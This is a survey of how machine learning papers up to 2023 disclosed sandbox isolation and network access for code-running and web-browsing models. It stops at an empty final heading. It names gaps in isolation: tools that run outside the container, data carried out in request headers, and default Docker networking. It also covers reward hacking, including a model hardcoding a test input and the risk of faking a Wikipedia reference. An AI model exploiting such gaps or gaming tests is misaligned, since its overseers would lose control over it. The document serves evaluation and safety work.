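# How machine learning papers have reported sandboxes and network access for tool-using models

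## What a sandbox is and what a paper can say about one

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program running inside it can affect. Programmers have long used sandboxes to run software they do not trust. Machine learning researchers began using them once language models could write code that someone had to run. Researchers rely on sandboxes more heavily for agents, which are models that run commands, browse the web and call other software over many steps with little human review between them.

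Anyone who publishes work on tool-using models has decided where the model's actions run and what they can reach. Readers learn of these decisions only if they are reported in a paper, a benchmark's release notes or a system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards). "We ran the code in a sandbox" could describe a laptop with a few file permissions, or a separate virtual machine with no network connection.

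### From text to a running process

A language model produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including building the model's prompts, passing on its tool calls and deciding when a run stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex CLI is different from OpenAI's 2021 code model, also named Codex, whose programs also ran in a sandbox.

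The harness first sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. One tool is a shell, which takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. Suppose a user wants a diagram added to a project's README file. The model replies with a structured request to run the shell tool with a command that prints the file. So far, nothing has happened outside the computer generating the text. The harness then runs the command in a new process, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user without a tool call.

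A limit can go at any point along this path. The harness can leave a tool off the list or require a person's approval before it runs a command. The operating system can restrict the process once it starts. The process can run inside a container or a virtual machine, and a firewall outside can filter its traffic. OpenAI's Codex guide, *Agent approvals & security*, describes a "sandbox mode" that determines what a command is technically able to do and an "approval policy" that determines when the agent must stop and ask. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts the options along three axes: which tools the model has, how well the host machine is protected, and what network access is allowed.

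Each limit covers only the actions that pass through it, a detail that short descriptions can easily omit. The Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool. Bolin points out that tools a user adds through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside software to a model, have to enforce their own limits. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations, has a similar gap. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for this part of Inspect, a tool's code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the commands it sends through the sandbox interface run in the container. Cutting off the container's network access therefore doesn't block Inspect's web search tool, which runs outside the container. Authors could truthfully write that the sandbox had no internet access even if the model searched the web throughout.

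### What the code shares with the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs use system calls to have it open files, start processes or send data. How strongly a sandbox protects the host machine depends largely on whether the host's kernel or a separate one handles those calls.

A plain process uses the host's kernel directly and has access to whatever files and connections its user account can use. Operating-system rules can restrict this access considerably, and Codex relies on such rules when it runs on a user's own computer. A container adds a separate view of the file system and of running processes, but it still shares the host's kernel. gVisor's developers object that, with either rules or a container, untrusted code can call the same kernel that enforces the restrictions, so one kernel flaw can be enough to let it escape. Their software, which began at Google,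 puts a substitute kernel between the code and the host's kernel. The substitute reimplements Linux's system calls in a different programming language, runs as an ordinary program, and makes only a restricted set of calls to the host's kernel on the code's behalf. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and a supervising program called a hypervisor stands between that kernel and the host. The gVisor team calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, though they use much more memory and take much longer to start.

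Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured the difference in five products sold or released for running AI-written code. They ran the same small workload in each and counted the distinct system calls that reached the host.

| Where the code runs | Kernel the code sees | What it shares with the host | Distinct host system calls, light workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain process | The host's | Kernel, plus the files and network open to its user account | Not measured |
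| Container | The host's | Kernel, plus any folders or devices the operator passes in | 57 |
| Container under gVisor | A substitute | The host kernel, through gVisor's restricted calls | 33 |
| Lightweight virtual machine (three products) | Its own | Hardware, through the hypervisor | 5 to 22 |

The ordering is what one would expect, but the class of isolation does not determine every result. The pair also counted how many of 14 risky kernel features code could reach in each product. It could reach 5 in gVisor, the fewest of any product, 11 in the container product and one of the virtual machine products, and 12 in another virtual machine product. They note that reaching a feature does not mean code can exploit it, and they refuse to add their measures into one score. Still, an author who names the product, its version and its settings tells the reader more than one who writes only "a virtual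 machine".

Some researchers also use "sandbox" for an environment in which a second language model simulates the tools' outputs. No command runs in such an environment, so there is nothing for a kernel to contain. Andronchik and Lokhmakov are careful to exclude this meaning.

### What the code can reach

Strong isolation from the host kernel does not restrict a sandbox's network access. gVisor's developers warn in their *Security Model* that an attacker does not need to break out of a container if a vulnerable service is reachable from inside it. The network policy, which determines the outside addresses a sandbox may contact, is a separate decision with a wide range of settings.

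The strictest sandboxes have no network access. Software tasks often need packages that weren't installed beforehand, and a sandbox can get these through a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages and is the only machine the sandbox can contact. The proxy itself can reach the internet, so the sandbox's isolation depends on how well the proxy limits what passes through it.

An allowlist, a list of the only addresses permitted, is looser, and how much looser depends on the list. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which covers the hosted version of Codex, describes a preset called "common dependencies" with about 70 domains. Much of the list is package indexes, but it also includes github.com, google.com and microsoft.com. GitHub hosts benchmarks and their solutions as well as packages, so "access to package hosts only" could mean quite different things in two papers.

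Some systems give the model stored copies of web pages instead of live ones. Codex's search tool does this by default, using an index that OpenAI maintains. The stored copies are meant to reduce the model's exposure to hostile instructions planted on live pages, but they can still contain the answer to a test question.

Read-only web access lets the sandbox load live pages, but only with the kinds of request meant for fetching them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, runs its tests on a platform called Hawk. Its *Sandbox Network Isolation* points out that a request's address or headers can still carry data out of the sandbox under this restriction, and that the receiving site can still act on the request. The next level, open internet access, lets the sandbox contact any public address and send it anything.

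The network policy can also change during a run. In OpenAI's hosted Codex, setup scripts have full internet access, but the agent is then offline by default. Harbor, a framework for evaluating agents, lets task authors set separate rules for each phase. The example in Harbor's *Network Policy* gives the environment an open network, limits the agent to two addresses while it works, and gives the program that checks the result no network access. A report of "no internet access" is therefore incomplete without the phases it applied to.

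### Why "runs in Docker" is not an answer

Docker is the usual software for building and running containers, and papers often name it as if the name described the isolation. The name roughly describes the kernel boundary, but readers can't tell from it whether the container had network access. Docker's *Networking overview* explains that containers have networking on by default and can make outgoing connections. If the host machine has internet access, so does the container, unless the operator restricts it.

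Harnesses built on Docker change this default differently. When a researcher supplies no configuration, or only a Dockerfile, Inspect writes a configuration that turns the network off. A custom configuration replaces Inspect's entirely, including the network setting, so Docker's default applies again. UK AISI warns users about this. Two teams could therefore both report "Inspect with Docker sandboxes" even though one team's sandboxes had no network access and the other's had full internet access.

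Even the configuration file may not be enough to show whether a sandbox had internet access. On METR's Hawk platform, a file that leaves networking out gives the sandbox no internet access, because Hawk's main system for running containers blocks any connection the file does not allow. Under plain Docker, the same file gives the sandbox outbound access. A reader who finds the file in a paper's repository would also need to know which platform ran it.

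Software versions raise a smaller problem of the same kind. A container starts from an image, a packaged file system with programs already installed, and authors usually identify the image by a tag such as "python:3.12-bookworm". The publisher can later point the same tag to a different image. Docker gives the example of a tag for version 3.19 of the Alpine operating system, which might point to release 3.19.1 one day and to 3.19.4 three months later. Docker's *Image digests* defines a digest as a SHA-256 hash of the image's content, a long string that changes if anything in the image changes. Anyone who downloads an image by its digest therefore gets exactly what the authors had. If an image exists for several types of processor, each version has its own digest, and the set has another. Inspect's default image uses a tag, so researchers who want a fixed environment have to specify the digest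 themselves. The digest doesn't cover the network policy, the host's kernel or anything the agent downloads during the run.

### Three reasons for isolating a model

One reason to use a sandbox is to protect other people and their systems. UK AISI wrote in its toolkit announcement that its main concern at the time was agents damaging infrastructure by accident, though it also runs evaluations that test whether a model can escape. Another reason is to make results repeatable. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software built around models, says sandboxing serves both purposes because it contains unintended side effects and makes failures reproducible enough to diagnose. The third reason is to keep answers out of the model's reach. Harbor's developers recommend restricting the network because of "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score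 without doing the task as intended. METR tells task authors to put hidden tests in a separate container with no network, so that the agent cannot contact it.

A sandbox can give runs the same starting point, protect people outside it, and keep scores valid, but these aims call for different measures. A pinned image with an open network makes the starting point consistent but doesn't protect anyone outside. A container with no network protects outsiders well enough, but the score means little if the agent can read a folder containing the reference solution. An allowlist that includes GitHub may be quite safe for outsiders and still let the model find a public benchmark's answers. A sandbox described as a safety measure may do nothing for the validity of the scores, and the reverse happens too, so a reader should not credit a paper with one kind of protection because it describes another.

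### Six questions for a paper

1. **Where do actions run?** The answer should cover every tool, including any that run outside the sandbox.
2. **What can be reached?** This means the network policy in each phase, and also the files and neighbouring services open to the agent.
3. **What enforces the limit?** An instruction in the prompt is a request. A firewall outside the sandbox is a barrier. Layers can also displace one another: Codex's own sandbox may not work inside a Docker container, and OpenAI then advises users to switch it off and have the container provide the isolation.
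4. **Was the limit tested?**
5. **What credentials or real accounts does the agent hold?** An agent may be able to use an account without ever seeing its password. Hawk can keep a secret outside the sandbox and attach it to approved requests as they leave, which prevents theft of the secret but still lets the agent act under that account.
6. **What unintended actions were seen?** Authors can answer only if they kept records and read them. A network boundary limits where an agent can go and has no bearing on what the agent does at the places it may visit.

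Answers also differ in how far a reader can rely on them. A setting is stated if the paper describes it in prose. It is checkable if the researchers publish something a reader can inspect, such as an image digest or a Harbor task file that specifies the network mode. Harbor adds some assurance because it rejects a run if the chosen platform does not declare support for the requested policy. A setting is tested if the researchers tried to do what it forbids from inside the sandbox and reported the result. OpenAI supplies a command that runs any program under the Codex sandbox, so a simple test of this kind takes little work.

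Even a careful organization can describe a sandbox in enough detail for others to check without having tested it. METR publishes its network rules in great detail, but acknowledges that Hawk does not probe a sandbox for escape routes before a sensitive run, and tells users to inspect the final settings themselves. The distinction between checkable and tested matters for the evaluations of July to November 2026 whose isolation failed or was misdescribed, and also for ordinary papers, especially those that leave a question unanswered. Andronchik and Lokhmakov never count an inconclusive result as a pass or a failure, and the same rule suits readers. If a paper doesn't mention the network, its policy is unknown, and a reader who assumes it is "none" is guessing.

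## 2017 to 2021: code models and the first web-browsing model

Before language models could use the web, researchers already had to decide what a web agent could access. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents completed web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks as questions and demonstrated on real websites how to answer them. The platform stored the HTTP traffic (the browser's requests and the responses it received) and used it to build an offline approximation of each site.

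Shi and colleagues used recordings because live pages change, and they wanted each task to stay the same from one attempt to the next. A recording also protects the site's owner, since an agent clicking on it can't alter the original, though the stated aim was only to make tasks reproducible. Because a recording holds only the traffic somebody captured, it suits tasks confined to a known site and is little use for open-ended search. The project's name later reappeared at OpenAI, where Casey Chu, a developer of the company's ChatGPT agent, gave the codename of its computer-use part as "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

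In 2021 OpenAI published papers on a code model and a web-browsing model. Programs written by the code model ran behind a firewall that blocked almost every network connection, while the browsing model used the live web during both training and use.

### Why authors had to run the code

Researchers had mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, often using BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts overlapping sequences of words. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, argued that this approach fails because a huge number of different programs can do the same job. When they plotted BLEU scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the two groups overlapped. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, found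 that BLEU scores on their benchmark rose as the problems got harder, even though the models solved fewer of them.

The alternative is to run the program on chosen inputs and check its outputs, as a unit test does. The model's text then becomes a process on somebody's computer. It becomes a great many processes, in fact, because of how researchers calculate the score. Chen and colleagues wrote a benchmark, HumanEval, of 164 short Python problems with tests. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they generated a larger number n, counted the c attempts that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

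1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the n all fail. Chen and colleagues set n at 200, so one evaluation of one model runs 164 × 200 = 32,800 programs, too many for anyone to read before running them. The same figure also appears in the example log in *human-eval*, OpenAI's public repository for the benchmark.

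Allowing more attempts per problem also raised the share of problems that the largest Codex model solved, from 28.8% with one attempt to over 70% with a hundred.

### The sandbox behind Codex

Chen and colleagues devote a three-paragraph section (2.3) to their sandbox. They first explain that running public or generated programs is a security risk, because public programs have unknown intent and generated programs are often incorrect. GitHub, where they collected Codex's training data, is known to contain malicious programs that alter their environment.

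Chen and colleagues then list four things the sandbox should stop a program from doing to a host or network: modifying it, gaining persistence on it (leaving behind something that outlasts the test), accessing sensitive resources on it, and exfiltrating data from it (sending data out). These goals protect OpenAI's machines and whatever is connected to them. Chen and colleagues addressed the validity of the scores separately, by writing the HumanEval problems by hand. GitHub already held more than ten public repositories of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and they did not want to test the model on answers it had seen.

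OpenAI trained its models on cloud services and Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, and the team wanted a sandbox that worked with both. Ordinary containers would have done so, but Chen and colleagues worried that a malicious container could compromise the host. They therefore chose gVisor, the substitute kernel described in the first section, as the main protection.

Chen and colleagues added firewall rules to protect neighbouring machines. The rules use eBPF, a mechanism for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, to block inbound and outbound connections "except for those required for experiment control". The paper doesn't define experiment control, but it presumably covers the traffic that delivers programs to the sandbox and collects the results.

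| Question | What section 2.3 contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where do actions run? | Containers under gVisor | gVisor's version and settings |
| What can be reached? | Only connections for experiment control | Which machines those are, and which files a program could read |
| What enforces the limit? | gVisor for the host, an eBPF firewall for the network | The rules themselves |
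| Was the limit tested? | Nothing | Whether anyone tried to break it |
| What credentials are present? | A goal of protecting sensitive resources | Whether the containers held any cloud credentials |
| What unintended actions were seen? | Nothing | Whether any program attempted something the sandbox blocked |

The description is only three paragraphs long, but it explains the kernel boundary, the network policy, the mechanism behind each, and why a plain container was not enough.

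The serious gap is testing. Chen and colleagues state what they wanted to prevent and which components they chose, but they describe no attempt from inside the sandbox to write to the host, open an outside connection or leave something running. A handful of programs written for the purpose would have tested much of this, and would have added very little to the 32,800 programs they ran for each evaluation. A firewall can also count the connections it refuses, and publishing that count would have given readers early evidence of how often model-written code tries to use the network.

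A later part of the same paper makes its account of network access less clear. To make training problems, Chen and colleagues ran the integration tests of open-source projects and recorded each function's inputs and outputs, which yielded about 40,000 problems. They followed each project's build commands to set up an environment, install dependencies and run the tests. They ran these tests in the same sandbox because the projects contained untrusted code.

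Installing dependencies usually means downloading packages, which the firewall as described would block. The team may have installed the packages beforehand or copied them in. Or it may have opened the firewall to a package index during setup, in which case the network policy for that phase was an allowlist. It isn't clear from their description which they did. The sandbox that ran HumanEval may well have been as closed as section 2.3 suggests, but the one that ran other people's projects may not have been, and those projects were arguably the more dangerous code.

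### HumanEval came with a warning

OpenAI released the HumanEval problems and the program that scores them, but left users to provide their own sandbox. OpenAI states in the README that the program exists to run untrusted model-generated code and strongly encourages users not to run it outside "a robust security sandbox". OpenAI also commented out the line that executes the generated code and put the warning directly above it, so users have to find and restore the line before any generated code will run.

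The full text of that warning, a code comment, is in a copy of the file in Shinn's *Reflexion*, a 2023 repository for a project on language agents. OpenAI's programmers considered overtly malicious code highly unlikely in response to these problems, but they thought the code might still act destructively "due to a lack of model capability or alignment". They were therefore warning about two different threats, incompetence and misalignment, even for a benchmark of beginner-level functions.

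The same file contains a function called a reliability guard, which disables a list of Python functions that delete files, stop other processes or start new ones before the generated code runs. The scorer also works in a temporary folder and by default stops each program after three seconds. These measures help keep generated code from accidentally disrupting the test, but they run in the same Python process as that code, and OpenAI warns in a comment that the guard is "NOT a security sandbox".

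The repository includes a check of its scoring. Users can run six sample programs and should get a pass rate of 0.5. Three of the samples return the right answer. Of the others, one sleeps for ten seconds, one waits for keyboard input, and one tries to delete a folder. The last looks like a test of containment, but it never returns the value the problem asks for. The scorer therefore marks it as failed whether or not the deletion succeeds, so a user could get exactly 0.5 on a machine with no protection.

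Because OpenAI disabled execution, every user had to decide whether and how to isolate the programs. The output doesn't record that decision. One team could restore the disabled line inside a locked-down virtual machine and another on a laptop, and both would get the same kind of results file. Readers therefore can't answer any of the six questions from the sentence "We evaluated on HumanEval", even though the paper behind the benchmark covers several of them. The choice can also affect the score, since OpenAI warns that some correct programs may fail if the system runs out of memory.

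Hugging Face, which hosts many of the field's models and datasets, adapted OpenAI's file for its *code_eval / execute.py*. OpenAI repeated the warning and the disabled line in *human-eval-infilling*, a later benchmark in which models fill gaps in code.

### Execution in APPS, MBPP and AlphaCode

Other groups ran model-written code on a similar scale but wrote much less about where it ran. APPS, the benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 10,000 problems from coding websites. Hendrycks and colleagues call executing arbitrary Python code "challenging" because each website has its own judging system and human solutions import many different standard modules. They merged the functions of several judges into one testing framework, so that solutions "are allowed to execute arbitrary Python code". They present this as a feature, whereas Chen and colleagues treat arbitrary code as a hazard. Their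 description of the framework does not cover isolation or network access.

They counted syntax errors by testing whether a Python tool could load each generated program as a module. Loading a Python module runs any statements outside its functions, so even this count involved executing generated code.

Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google introduced MBPP, a set of 974 simple Python problems, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). For each full evaluation, they sampled 80 programs for each of the 500 test problems, 40,000 in total, and ran each program against three tests. Their methods section gives the sampling temperature and the number of samples, but not the kind of machine or sandbox in which the programs ran. Google may well have used strong isolation, but readers cannot tell from the paper.

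Austin and colleagues put the three tests in the model's prompt, and very occasionally the model wrote a program that recognised the test inputs instead of solving the problem. A sandbox would not have prevented this, because the answers were already in the prompt. When asked for a function to identify Woodall numbers, a particular sequence of integers, the model wrote one that returned true for 383, the one positive example in the tests, and false for everything else. The researchers also wrote harder tests for 50 problems and estimated that the solutions to about 12% of the problems they had counted as solved would fail them.

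*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's system for contest problems. AlphaCode generates a large set of programs for each problem, runs them on the example tests in the problem description, discards those that fail, and groups the rest to pick a few for submission. The submissions must then pass hidden tests, and the main setting allows ten submissions per problem. Li and colleagues also generated extra tests for their own dataset. They found that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed the tests in existing datasets could be wrong, and that the extra tests reduced this to 4%.

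In this design, model-written code runs at two points. The researchers first run the candidate programs themselves to filter them, and in a real contest the organiser's server then runs the far smaller number that are submitted. Li and colleagues carefully set out which tests a system may use, how many programs it may submit and how to average the results. These evaluation rules govern what information the system gets but don't cover the isolation of the machines that run the code.

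Chen and colleagues concluded that ordinary containers were not safe enough for running these programs. The other papers dealt with much the same programs, and their brevity is partly understandable. The programs were short, the models were weak by later standards, and an accidental deletion was more likely than an attack. But readers can't tell whether the authors disagreed with Chen and colleagues, already had better infrastructure, or had not considered whether containers were safe enough.

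### WebGPT and the live web

A code sandbox can work without internet access, but a model that answers questions by searching the web needs either access or a stored copy of most of the web. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model, to answer long questions from a Reddit forum by browsing and citing what it found. At each step the model received a text summary of the current page and had to reply with one of a few commands: search, follow a numbered link, find text on the page, quote a passage, scroll, go back or stop. The harness ignored any other output but counted it towards the limit on actions.

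OpenAI's harness sent each of the model's searches to Microsoft's Bing service, and a script fetched any page the model chose and converted it to plain text. The model never ran code or controlled a browser directly.

In section 6.5, "Risks of live web access", Nakano and colleagues state that WebGPT had live web access both in training and in use, and that this could pose risks to the user and to other people. For example, a model with access to web forms could edit a Wikipedia article to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. The people who demonstrated browsing for the model would never have done this, but Nakano and colleagues thought that training would probably reinforce the behavior if the model stumbled on it, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high reward.

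The WebGPT paper judges the risk that the model would exploit real-world side effects to be "very low". The model could interact with the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following existing links, so it could not directly edit Wikipedia. The paper accepts, citing a science fiction novel, that a capable enough system might find a way around such limits, but WebGPT's abilities seemed far below what that would take. For future models, the paper argues that the burden of proving that web access is safe should rise with capability, "even at train time". It suggests that tripwire tests, which plant opportunities for misbehaviour and raise an alarm when a model takes one, could help catch problems early.

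An appendix to the paper describes a second set of limits, which protect the results. The harness removed links to Reddit and Quora so that the model could not copy answers from them. It also blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question, or with the reference answer where there was one, "to prevent the model from cheating". These measures came years before search-time contamination became a common worry. A ten-word match will miss a paraphrase, and in describing the filter, Nakano and colleagues don't report how often it blocked a page.

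### How well the low-risk argument holds

The argument holds for its own example, editing Wikipedia, which requires submitting a form. WebGPT had no command for submitting forms, and the harness enforced the list of commands, so the model could not make an edit.

Describing the risk of the two permitted interactions as very low, however, assumes that searching and following links have no side effects. This is mostly true, since by convention a link only fetches a page. But a site's owner can attach an effect to a link, such as confirming a subscription or recording a vote, which is METR's point about read-only access. WebGPT's limits were somewhat tighter than METR's read-only setting, because the model could choose only among existing links and could not compose an address. Its search queries were free text, though they went to a single company. The risk also depends on whether the script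 that fetched pages was logged in anywhere, since many links with effects do nothing for an anonymous visitor. Section 6.5 does not cover accounts or credentials.

Nakano and colleagues' point about reinforcement makes this assumption more important than it looks. If training strengthens any behavior that earns reward, a harmful action has to be unavailable, not just rare, unless the model has too few chances to find it. Their training settings specify 256 parallel copies of the environment, each producing 256 model outputs per round, and they stopped training the largest model after 18 rounds. That gave it about 1.2 million outputs, counting written answers as well as browsing commands. The reward came from a model trained on human preferences between answers with references, so it might have rewarded a convincing fake reference. However, they didn't use reinforcement learning in the three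 models they chose for the main evaluations, because it added little once they were already picking the best of many sampled answers.

The capability half of the argument is harder to assess, because "seem far below" is a judgement that Nakano and colleagues don't support with any measurement in that section. It was very probably right for a 2021 model that kept only a written summary between steps. As models improve, this half weakens and the argument has to rely more on the list of commands. Nakano and colleagues expected this, which is why they wanted the burden of proof to rise. By 2026, agents had changed real web pages during evaluations, and the Wikipedia example no longer seemed implausible.

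Nakano and colleagues did not say what evidence would meet the burden of proof, at what level of capability a developer would owe more of it, or who would judge it. The tripwire tests remained a suggestion, although WebGPT would have been an easy model to try them on. For instance, a test could have offered the model a harmless dummy link labelled as an edit button and recorded whether the model clicked it. Records also existed for a simpler check, which was to inspect the model's browsing for unintended actions. Nakano and colleagues count it as an advantage of WebGPT that a person can inspect the entire browsing process, but their discussion of live web access includes no results from such a check.

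## 2022 and 2023: tool use by prompting and the first autonomous agents

OpenAI trained WebGPT on people's demonstrations of browsing. Google took a similar approach with LaMDA, a conversational model that could consult a search service, a calculator and a translator. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers use those tools to research the model's claims and rewrite its answers. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the crowdworkers, using 40,000 turns of dialogue that few groups outside a large company could have paid to collect.

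Later that year, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) got a model to use tools mostly by prompting it rather than changing its weights. The prompt contained six worked examples for a question-answering benchmark and three for a fact-checking one. Each example alternates between thoughts, actions and observations, which are the text the tool returned. The model continues the pattern, and a script runs each action it writes and adds the result to the prompt.

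Yao and colleagues used PaLM, a Google model that outsiders could not access. Their released code, *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), runs on GPT-3 instead, and its README lists little more than an OpenAI key and a few software packages as requirements. GPT-3 did about as well as PaLM, completing 78.4% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, compared with PaLM's 70.9%, and 35.8% of the tasks in a simulated shop, compared with 40%.

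In March 2023 the programmer Simon Willison reduced the harness to a few dozen lines in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*. In his prompt, he lists three actions and tells the model to pause after requesting one. The script looks for a line that starts with "Action:", calls the matching Python function and sends the output back to the model, for at most five rounds. Willison introduced the project with "Let's do that now!" after describing a "popular nightmare scenario for AI" in which somebody gives a model tools and it breaks free of its environment.

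In this arrangement the model runs on OpenAI's servers, and its tools run on the same computer as the script. OpenAI had used gVisor to protect its cloud infrastructure from code generated by Codex. A student calling the API from a laptop also had to decide how to protect the computer, but may not have realized it.

### A calculator, an encyclopedia and an interpreter

How much a paper needs to explain depends on what input the tool accepts. A calculator that takes only numbers and four operators can't open a file or contact a server, whatever the model writes. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a calculator like this, a simple Python script that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, rounds to two decimal places and returns nothing for an invalid expression. That one-sentence description is nearly a full disclosure because, although the script could have a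 bug, a reader knows what it was meant to allow.

Willison's script also has a tool called "calculate", which passes the model's text to Python's eval function. The script stops if the name of the action is not on its list of three, but it does not check the text that follows the name. The model can therefore run any Python expression, not just arithmetic, in the same process that holds the user's OpenAI key. Willison calls the script "not a very robust implementation at all". Because he published all of the code, readers can easily see the problem, which they could not have done from a paper that included only the words "we gave the model a calculator".

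Thoppilan and colleagues explain that LaMDA's calculator takes "135+7721" and returns "7856", and that it cannot parse a question about a tennis player's age. Both facts are consistent with either a four-operator script or a call to eval, so they don't show how the calculator was implemented.

When a paper gives a model an encyclopedia tool, readers need to know whether the tool consults a live site or a stored copy, and whether it can do anything besides read. Toolformer's search tool ranks passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia by keyword, so the same query always gives the same result and doesn't need to leave the researchers' own machines. ReAct's tool lets the model search for a page and get its first five sentences, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. ReAct calls this a "Wikipedia web API" and mentions that some of the benchmark's answers were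 out of date, which suggests that the model was reading the live site. If so, someone repeating the experiment a year later would be searching a slightly different Wikipedia.

LaMDA's search service sits between the two. It could return snippets from the open web with their addresses, but the model received only the text and had no action for opening a page. Thoppilan and colleagues also capped the number of queries per answer (four in their worked example) to prevent an endless loop. The cap did not restrict what a query could contain.

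A general Python interpreter needs by far the most explanation of any tool, because the model can do anything the process can do. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) appeared within weeks of each other. (Wenhu Chen led the second paper, and Mark Chen the Codex paper.) Both had the model write its reasoning as a Python program and let an interpreter produce the answer, because language models of the time could often plan the solution to a word problem but then got the arithmetic wrong. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, PAL raised Codex's score from 65.6% to 72.0%.

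The programs were mostly short arithmetic calculations, but there were many of them. Gao and colleagues improved their GSM8K score further by sampling 40 programs per problem and taking the most common answer. For 1,319 problems, that came to 52,760 programs, well over the 32,800 in one of OpenAI's HumanEval runs. Chen, Ma and colleagues also sampled 40 programs per problem, for a total of about 547,000 programs across seven datasets. Both groups accessed Codex through OpenAI, so the programs were generated on OpenAI's machines but had to be run elsewhere.

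### ReAct's ethics statement

Of these groups, only Yao and colleagues discuss what a model might do to the outside world. In an ethics statement at the end of the paper, they warn that a model connected to the web or to physical equipment could look up private information or take harmful actions. They reduced the risk by restricting their model to Wikipedia and the simulated shop WebShop, and by leaving dangerous actions out of the design. They write that models "cannot really buy products on WebShop the research benchmark, or edit Wikipedia".

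ReAct's model, like WebGPT, could not edit Wikipedia because it had no action for editing. In WebShop, the model did have an action for buying, which the task required it to use. The purchase was harmless because the shop was a replica that listed 1.18 million real products but sold nothing. If somebody reused the prompt on a real shop, the model could make real purchases.

The statement is brief, but it describes what the model could reach better than many longer papers do. It names the sites and explains why nothing the model did there could matter. It doesn't cover the machine that ran the script. For ReAct this is a fairly small omission, because the model could only fill in the blanks of fixed actions and never supplied code. It matters more once people extend the system. The README tells users to keep their OpenAI key in an environment variable and points those with other tasks to LangChain,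 a popular library for building agents. If a user then adds a Python tool that runs in the same process, the model's code can read the key.

### What the five papers disclose

| System | What the model could call | Where the tools ran | What network they reached | Limits the authors describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Search, calculator, translator | Not stated | Search returned open-web snippets; otherwise not stated | A maximum number of queries |
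| ReAct | Three Wikipedia actions, a simulated shop, a text game | Not stated | Wikipedia, apparently live | No real purchases, no edits |
| PAL | Python | "A standard Python interpreter", machine not stated | Not stated | None |
| Program of Thoughts | Python 3.8 with SymPy, an algebra library | Machine not stated | Not stated | No imports beyond preset modules |
| Toolformer | Arithmetic, stored Wikipedia, a calendar, two other models | Not stated | Not stated | Four operators; one call per input |

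A blank in this table means the information is unknown, not that the team went without a sandbox. "A standard Python interpreter," for example, could have run in a container, in a virtual machine or on someone's desktop computer.

PAL and Program of Thoughts are the most useful pair to compare because their experiments are so alike, with the same model and many of the same problems. Gao and colleagues do not discuss the danger of running generated code in PAL. Chen, Ma and colleagues warn in the limitations section of a later version of Program of Thoughts, which also cites work from 2023, that such code could contain "dangerous or risky code snippets". They give the deletion of a directory as an example and say they blocked the model from importing modules beyond a preset list. A difference in risk can't explain why only one paper discusses the danger, since the experiments were so similar.

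The import block is useful, but it is a weak barrier and not a network policy. Python's ordinary tools for deleting files and opening connections have to be imported, so a program that used them by accident would fail. But the paper's pseudocode runs each program with exec, which executes code inside the current process. If the real system worked the same way, the block was in the process it was meant to restrict, as HumanEval's reliability guard was.

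Chen, Ma and colleagues worried that the block might make their method less useful on tasks other than maths. It seems to have done very little harm on maths. Their system scored 71.6% on GSM8K, compared with 72.0% for PAL, and 85.2% on SVAMP, another set of word problems, compared with 79.4% for PAL. The two systems used different prompts, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of the block.

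Schick and colleagues were much more forthcoming about keeping answers out of the model's reach. They disabled Toolformer's Wikipedia search for a benchmark whose statements came from Wikipedia. They also disabled its question-answering tool, itself a language model, for three question-answering benchmarks, because one of them had supplied the tool's training data. The paper explains each of these access restrictions next to the score it affects. Authors evidently knew how to report a limit on a tool when they thought it affected the results.

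Several of the groups also read records of what their models had done, but they were looking for mistakes in reasoning. Yao and colleagues sorted 100 ReAct runs by hand. Among the failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% came from unhelpful search results. They had no category for actions that the model should not have taken, and with only three Wikipedia actions available, almost nothing would have fit in it. Python programs might have contained such actions. Gao and colleagues read 25 programs to check that they were correct, and Chen, Ma and colleagues classified 198 wrong answers by type of error. Neither group reports whether any program tried to access a file or open a connection, and Chen, Ma and colleagues don't report how often their import block stopped something.

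### Agents with money and accounts

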